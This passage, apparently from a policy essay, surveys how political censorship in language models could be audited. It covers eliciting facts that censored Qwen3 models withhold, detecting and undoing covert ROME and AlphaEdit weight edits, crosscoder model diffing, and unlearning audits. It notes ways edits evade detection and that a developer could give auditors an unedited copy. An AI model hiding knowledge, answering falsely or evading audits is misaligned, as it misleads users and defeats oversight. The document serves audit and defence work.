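Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that neither the Board nor Waight and colleagues showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. Meta declined to comment on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. If the companies never chose these restrictions, a law against secretly altering a model's answers would not cover them. A developer whose model refused to criticise Xi Jinping could still truthfully swear that it had made no political edits, and its public record of removals would be blank.

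A rule about results would catch more. It could require developers to test their models on matching requests about many countries and publish the differences. But a standard would be hard to set. If the law required equal refusal rates, GPT-5.2 would nearly pass despite refusing almost a quarter of requests, and a model that refused all political criticism would pass.

Correcting an accidental restriction also requires a deliberate political choice. To reduce the influence of state media, a developer would have to decide which articles count as propaganda and filter them out. A government could demand that opposition newspapers be filtered out in the same way.

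The law could still treat the two situations differently, by forbidding secret restrictions that a developer chose and requiring developers to test for unintended ones and disclose what they find. A company that saw the test results and released the model unchanged could no longer say it didn't know about the restrictions.

### What nobody has measured

This research barely covers religion. CEIAS included religious freedom among its 40 topics, and Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored 77% of questions about the Dalai Lama, but both concern religion as a political issue for China. None of these studies tested whether models satirise one faith as readily as another, so we have little evidence on whether models already restrict the satire that believers might ask a developer to delete.

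The tests also mostly bypassed consumer apps. In manual checks, Pan and Xu noticed that some Chinese services shut down whole conversations, a form of restriction their main experiment could not capture.

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of it shows a developer has deleted political knowledge from the weights of a widely used model. The experiments measured models' answers rather than the knowledge in their weights. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer nearly all the questions it had censored, so it still held much of the knowledge. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly concludes that the training behind Llama 3.1's neutral answers left the model's partisan structure intact. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may have held the correct information without giving it, or may never have learned who he was because censors had already removed him from the Chinese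 web.

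## Whether outsiders can find out what was removed

When a model wrongly describes Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, an outside auditor needs to know whether it also holds the correct answer. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has few ways to find out. One who has the weights can look for traces of an edit, and one who has a second model or an earlier version can compare the two.

### Asking the model

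*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether censored Chinese models still hold the facts they leave out. The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3 answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the final test. To score the answers, they took more than 1,500 facts from the responses of GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that discusses these subjects freely.

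Casademunt and colleagues put each question to two Qwen3 models ten times. The answers were often false but occasionally correct. The smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, revealed 26% of the facts in ten answers per question. After they trained it on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. None of the training examples concerned the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts.

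That method requires the weights. Others only change the text the model receives, and the two best of these also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights. They made the answers considerably more truthful, though no method eliminated false ones. Outsiders may not be able to use all of these methods on a closed model, because its developer controls part of the text it receives.

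The Qwen3 models were also good at detecting their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues gave a model its own answer but attributed it to another model, it assessed the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. An auditor could use such assessments to pick out suspicious answers for checking.

If questioning brings out a fact, the developer has not removed it. If it doesn't, the developer may have removed the fact, the model may never have learned it, or the auditor may have asked in the wrong way. Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects Chinese models tend to censor, and they had an uncensored model to supply the facts. Other auditors might lack both advantages, as they would when looking for a little-known strike that every major model leaves out.

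### Looking for edits in the weights

An auditor with full access to a system can easily expose a hidden instruction. Hu and colleagues point out that the auditor can delete the instruction and ask the question again, because the model underneath has not changed. This test doesn't work for a change to the weights, which has no separate part to delete.

Youssef and colleagues, who had warned that models could be edited secretly and with few resources, tried to detect such edits in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They used ROME to replace single facts in several models, then tried to identify the new object of each fact from the edited weights. For example, if an edit made a model place the Space Needle in Paris, they tried to recover the word "Paris" without knowing that the edit concerned the Space Needle.

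Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of the model to produce the new object in response to five meaningless tokens. They used 600 edits for training and others for testing. The method named the right object in 96% of cases for Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and 91% for Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. The figures were 91% and 87% for kinds of fact that had not appeared in training. They think the method works mainly because ROME makes the new object far more prominent than it would be in an ordinary fact. They made their training edits on a clean copy of the model, which a real auditor might not have.

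An auditor who knows the object still does not know which fact someone changed. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the kind of fact, such as where something is located. For Llama 3, it was right 92% of the time when choosing between two kinds, but only 27% of the time when choosing among 30. This is a serious weakness for detecting removals. Li and colleagues, for example, removed facts by replacing them with refusals such as "I don't know". An auditor who recovered those words would learn that someone had suppressed a fact, but not which one.

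Youssef and colleagues then tried to undo edits without knowing what they were. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition sorts by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ, and σ is its size. A ROME edit is also one column multiplied by one row, and it is large, so it should lie mostly within the first few components. Dropping those components should remove the edit.

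Suppose the original matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit adds 8 to the first number. The edited matrix has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), and its components have sizes 9 and 1. Dropping the larger component leaves the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which removes the edit but also the original 1 in the first row. A real matrix has many more components, so losing a few usually does less damage.

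The table shows the best result for each model in a test of 310 edits. Youssef and colleagues used the first token of an answer to judge whether the answer had returned.

| Model | Components dropped | Original answer returned | Inserted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

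In one failure, an edit had changed Qwen2.5's answer for the maker of the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, and the model still answered Nissan after the attempt to undo it. In some other cases, the edited answer disappeared but the original did not come back.

Dropping components can also help show whether anyone has edited a model at all. Youssef and colleagues dropped up to 15 components, one after another, and had the model continue the same passages each time. An edited Llama 3 produced an average of 1.84 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.36 for the unedited version. The difference is a useful clue but weak evidence about any single model.

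These methods worked much less well on AlphaEdit, which limits the damage an edit does to other knowledge. They identified only about 3% of the new objects in Llama 3. Undoing an AlphaEdit change in that model required removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix, and even this restored the original answer only 64% of the time.

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that they could train a classifier to detect ROME edits in GPT2-XL accurately, but that such detectors did poorly on editing methods they had not been trained on. They also state that changes to weights are difficult to undo without the original model. Their reversal experiments covered edits made through the prompt, so Youssef and colleagues' results are better evidence on this point. Those results suggest that ROME edits are easier to undo than Mao, Lin and colleagues state, but that they are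 largely right about AlphaEdit.

Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal an edit. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to insert misinformation into Llama 3, its score on a set of general yes-or-no questions went from 62.2% to 61.1%.

### Comparing two different models

Software developers use a "diff" tool to see which lines of a program have changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents a similar tool for comparing language models from different companies. It breaks both models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally represents one concept.

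An ordinary crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models. It tends to favour shared features, because those help to reconstruct the activity of both models, so it can miss features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some features for each model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one of the languages.

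If x is a model's activity on a piece of text, training adjusts the features to make this sum as small as possible:

|x(A) − rebuilt from A's own and shared features|² + |x(B) − rebuilt from B's own and shared features|²

A's own features do not appear in the second term, so training has no reason to make them useful for B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, both with 8 billion weights. Their crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activity recorded while the models processed the same web pages and chats. They first had to line up the pairs, because one model might treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Recording the activity took about a day on three processors, and training took another day on one, so a university could afford such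 a comparison.

One of Qwen's own features responded to text about dissent, persecution and human rights in China. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when Jiralerspong and Bricken weakened the feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. They repeated this with 30 questions about China and had a Claude model rate the answers. Weakening or strengthening the feature changed how closely Qwen followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but had almost no effect on Llama.

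Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims that the United States was superior to other countries. Weakening it had no clear effect. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion weights, with a small DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model had a party alignment feature much like Qwen's, but DeepSeek built that model from Qwen3, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it would be in an unrelated model. GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

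The crosscoder found the political features without any instruction to look for politics, but the researchers already expected those features from earlier work. Their instructions to Claude for screening the results also listed censorship as a possible concern. Only the copyright feature surprised them, so the claim that this method can reveal problems nobody has thought of rests mainly on one example.

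The method also produces many false alarms. More than 9,000 of the reserved features were active and had a clear meaning. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, but most of these concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Similar features often appeared on both lists, and both models refuse such requests in much the same way. Some features that got the top score for belonging to only one model were about hiking trails or dowries.

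The method can also miss features. The party alignment feature appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the Taiwan feature appeared in only two. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its researchers had not yet applied the method to the most advanced models.

To find a removal, an auditor would look for a feature that the comparison model has and the suspect model lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that the suspect model might still contain the concept but represent it differently. A difference also does not show whether the developer intended it. In early experiments, the method worked poorly when comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself, the comparison an auditor would most want after an unlearning procedure.

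### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, developed a test for auditors who have both the original model and the unlearned version. The auditor gives both versions a mixture of passages, some of which the developer tried to make the model forget, and checks whether a simple classifier can identify those passages from the model's internal activity. If it can do so with the unlearned version, that version still contains some information about the passages, even if it no longer repeats them.

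Let Y be whether a passage belongs to the forget set, B the original model's activity and U the unlearned model's activity. I stands for the amount of information, measured in bits, that the activity gives about Y. Then:

I(Y; B) = information found only in B + information found in both

I(Y; U) = information found only in U + information found in both

Unlearning removed the information found only in the original model and left behind whatever is also in the unlearned one. If half the passages come from the forget set, one bit of information per passage is enough to classify every passage correctly as inside or outside that set. Goel and colleagues estimate how much information remains by training one classifier on each version of the model and requiring the two classifiers to give matching answers.

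They tested this on the invented authors in TOFU. The table shows results for Google's Gemma model with 9 billion weights, and compares the remaining information with a common score for how closely a model's behaviour matches that of one that never saw the data.

| Method | Score for outward forgetting | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.73 | 0.23 |
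| Representation misdirection | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Retraining without the data | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The model treated with negative preference optimization behaved as if it had forgotten more than the one treated with representation misdirection, but internally it had kept more than three times as much information. Fine-tuning attacks also tended to be more successful on models that kept more information, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.71, depending on the model family. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a passage was in the training data.

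The same approach works for a single question. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give for its belonging to the forget set, the risk that the model still holds the information is:

risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

For a question about a book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probability fell from 0.95 with the original model to 0.17 with the unlearned one. The risk is therefore 0.56 × 0.22, or about 0.12, which suggests the unlearning worked. For a question about another author's writing style, the probability fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, so the risk is about 0.82. A privacy regulator might use such a score to check whether a developer had removed a model's knowledge of a man's old conviction, though someone would have to show the auditor the article about the conviction.

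Because the estimate is a lower bound, it can prove that the unlearning was incomplete but not that the information is gone. Representation misdirection did best on this test, yet fine-tuning reversed its effects relatively quickly in experiments by Glarou and Jaggi and by Shilov and colleagues. The test also measures whether a classifier can recognise the passages, which is not quite the same as whether the model can state the facts in them. Goel and colleagues tried it only on material that they had added to a model by fine-tuning, whereas accounts of a famous massacre would have been spread throughout a model's original training data.

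Goel and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals is "a prerequisite for a meaningful and trustworthy audit". They compare it to software security, where reading a program's source code gives much stronger assurance than trying to break in from outside. For their test, the auditor must also have the model's earlier version and know what the developer tried to remove.

### When there is no trace to find

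Removal is hardest to detect when developers filter the knowledge out of the training data. An auditor has no edit to trace and no hidden knowledge to recover, and there may be no unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

An outsider can compare the model with one from another company, but a gap in the model's knowledge has many possible explanations. The developer might have filtered out accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or it might simply have used less text about China. If all the major developers filtered out the same history, a comparison of their models would not reveal the gap.

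The best evidence would be the documents the filter discarded. An auditor could sort them by subject and see whether a filter labelled as quality control had mostly removed accounts of a protest. A comparison model like Moonshot's would show how much difference the filtering made, but only on the subjects the auditor thought to test.

| What the developer did | What an auditor would need | What could still defeat the audit |
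|---|---|---|
| Added a hidden instruction or filter | The complete system as users encounter it | The developer changes it after the audit |
| Edited a single fact | The edited weights, and preferably the original ones | An editing method the auditor hasn't trained for |
| Made the model unlearn a subject | Both sets of weights and the forget set | Knowledge that the test misses but fine-tuning can restore |
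| Filtered the training data | The discarded documents, the filter's settings and any comparison model | Incomplete records of what the filter discarded |

With a closed model, the auditor would also need proof that the weights they examine are the ones the public uses. Otherwise a developer could hand over an unedited copy and keep running the edited one.

As with public records of removals, checking the removal of a pathogen protocol requires secrecy that isn't needed for facts about a massacre. Only a few vetted auditors should see the forget set or the original weights, which still contain the protocol.

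### Who can get this access now

Most of the experiments described here used open-weight models. Anyone can examine these models, but the developer may not have published the version from before a change.

For closed models, the law mainly gives access to regulators. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It may do this when a developer's documents are insufficient to check compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. Removing knowledge of a massacre from a model might not qualify on either ground, because the Act does not require developers to tell the public about it.

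Under the GDPR, privacy regulators can demand the information they need for an investigation and inspect a company's equipment. They could use these powers to check whether a developer had erased someone's personal data, but not to look for general gaps in a model's knowledge of history.

In the United States, the FTC can demand a company's records, but federal testing of unreleased models is officially voluntary and concerns hacking. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives independent researchers access to a model's weights.

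China's Interim Measures require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. These inspectors could probably find out more about what was removed than any outsider in Europe or America, but they work for the government that may have wanted it removed.

None of these rules gives a journalist or historian a right to examine a closed model's weights. They also do not generally require a developer to keep the version from before a removal. If the developer deletes that version, even a regulator with full access to the current model cannot run Goel and colleagues' test.
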